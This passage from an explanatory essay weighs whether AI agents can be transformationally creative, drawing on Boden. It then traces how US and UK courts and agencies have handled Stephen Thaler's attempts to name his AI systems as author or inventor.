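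*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents built on language models do not reach transformational creativity, although they already produce valuable, novel and surprising results. Such agents can make up their own actions, which in theory would let them transform the space they work in. But they choose those actions by sampling from a model of human language, so they remain subject to human limits. This is the data-limit view again, which is weaker for models that also learn from automatic checks. The paper acknowledges that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible.

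The answer depends partly on how we describe the space. If the space is all possible strings of symbols, everything a language model writes is exploratory, and so is everything Einstein published. If the space is the physics of 1904, relativity transforms it, and a machine's theory could do so too. A critic who uses the broad description for the machine and the narrow one for the person has already assumed that only the person can transform a space.

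A standard that demands transformation would also exclude most people, who spend their lives combining and exploring ideas. Boden thinks AI can model all three kinds of creativity, sometimes with impressive results. She considers whether a computer could "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer. In *State of the art* (2000), she told readers who doubted that computers could really be creative that she agreed with them, though perhaps for largely different reasons.

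### What the law decides

Courts must answer this question when someone applies for a right that depends on it, and the computer scientist Stephen Thaler has made them do so several times. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, he named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author.

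A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal without comment on 2 March 2026. The appeals court's decision therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. The justices could still take up the question in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes.

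Thaler had already lost patent cases in the US and the UK, where he had named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. In 2022 a US appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion. In 2021 South Africa, which does not examine the substance of patent applications, had granted him a patent with DABUS as the inventor.

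Most people who use AI want the credit for themselves. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that writing prompts generally doesn't give a person enough control over the output to be its author, although people can claim what they add or rearrange themselves.

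Under these rules, there may be nobody to credit. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a coating that sheds ice, and it gives her a complete recipe she would never have thought of. She may not have conceived the invention, and the model can't be an inventor. The engineers who trained the model have no claim either, because they had never heard of the coating.

The reasons for the decisions have little to do with whether a machine can originate anything. The court that ruled on Thaler's picture noted that US copyright lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, can pass to the author's heirs, and requires a signature to transfer. Machines have no lifetimes, heirs or signatures in this sense, so the judges concluded that Congress meant only people to count as authors. Congress could change the statute, but the picture would still have been made in the same way.

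Thaler also argued that he should count as the author because he had built and used the machine. This would give the credit to the programmer, but the court did not consider the argument because he had failed to raise it properly with the Copyright Office. Britain has had a similar rule since 1988. If a computer generates a work with no human author, whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it is legally treated as the author. The government has since consulted on removing this rule.

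The two countries' laws can thus give different answers about the same picture, made in the same way. Even when only people are involved, the legal author is not always the person who did the creative work. If an employee composes a jingle as part of her job, US law normally treats her employer as the author.
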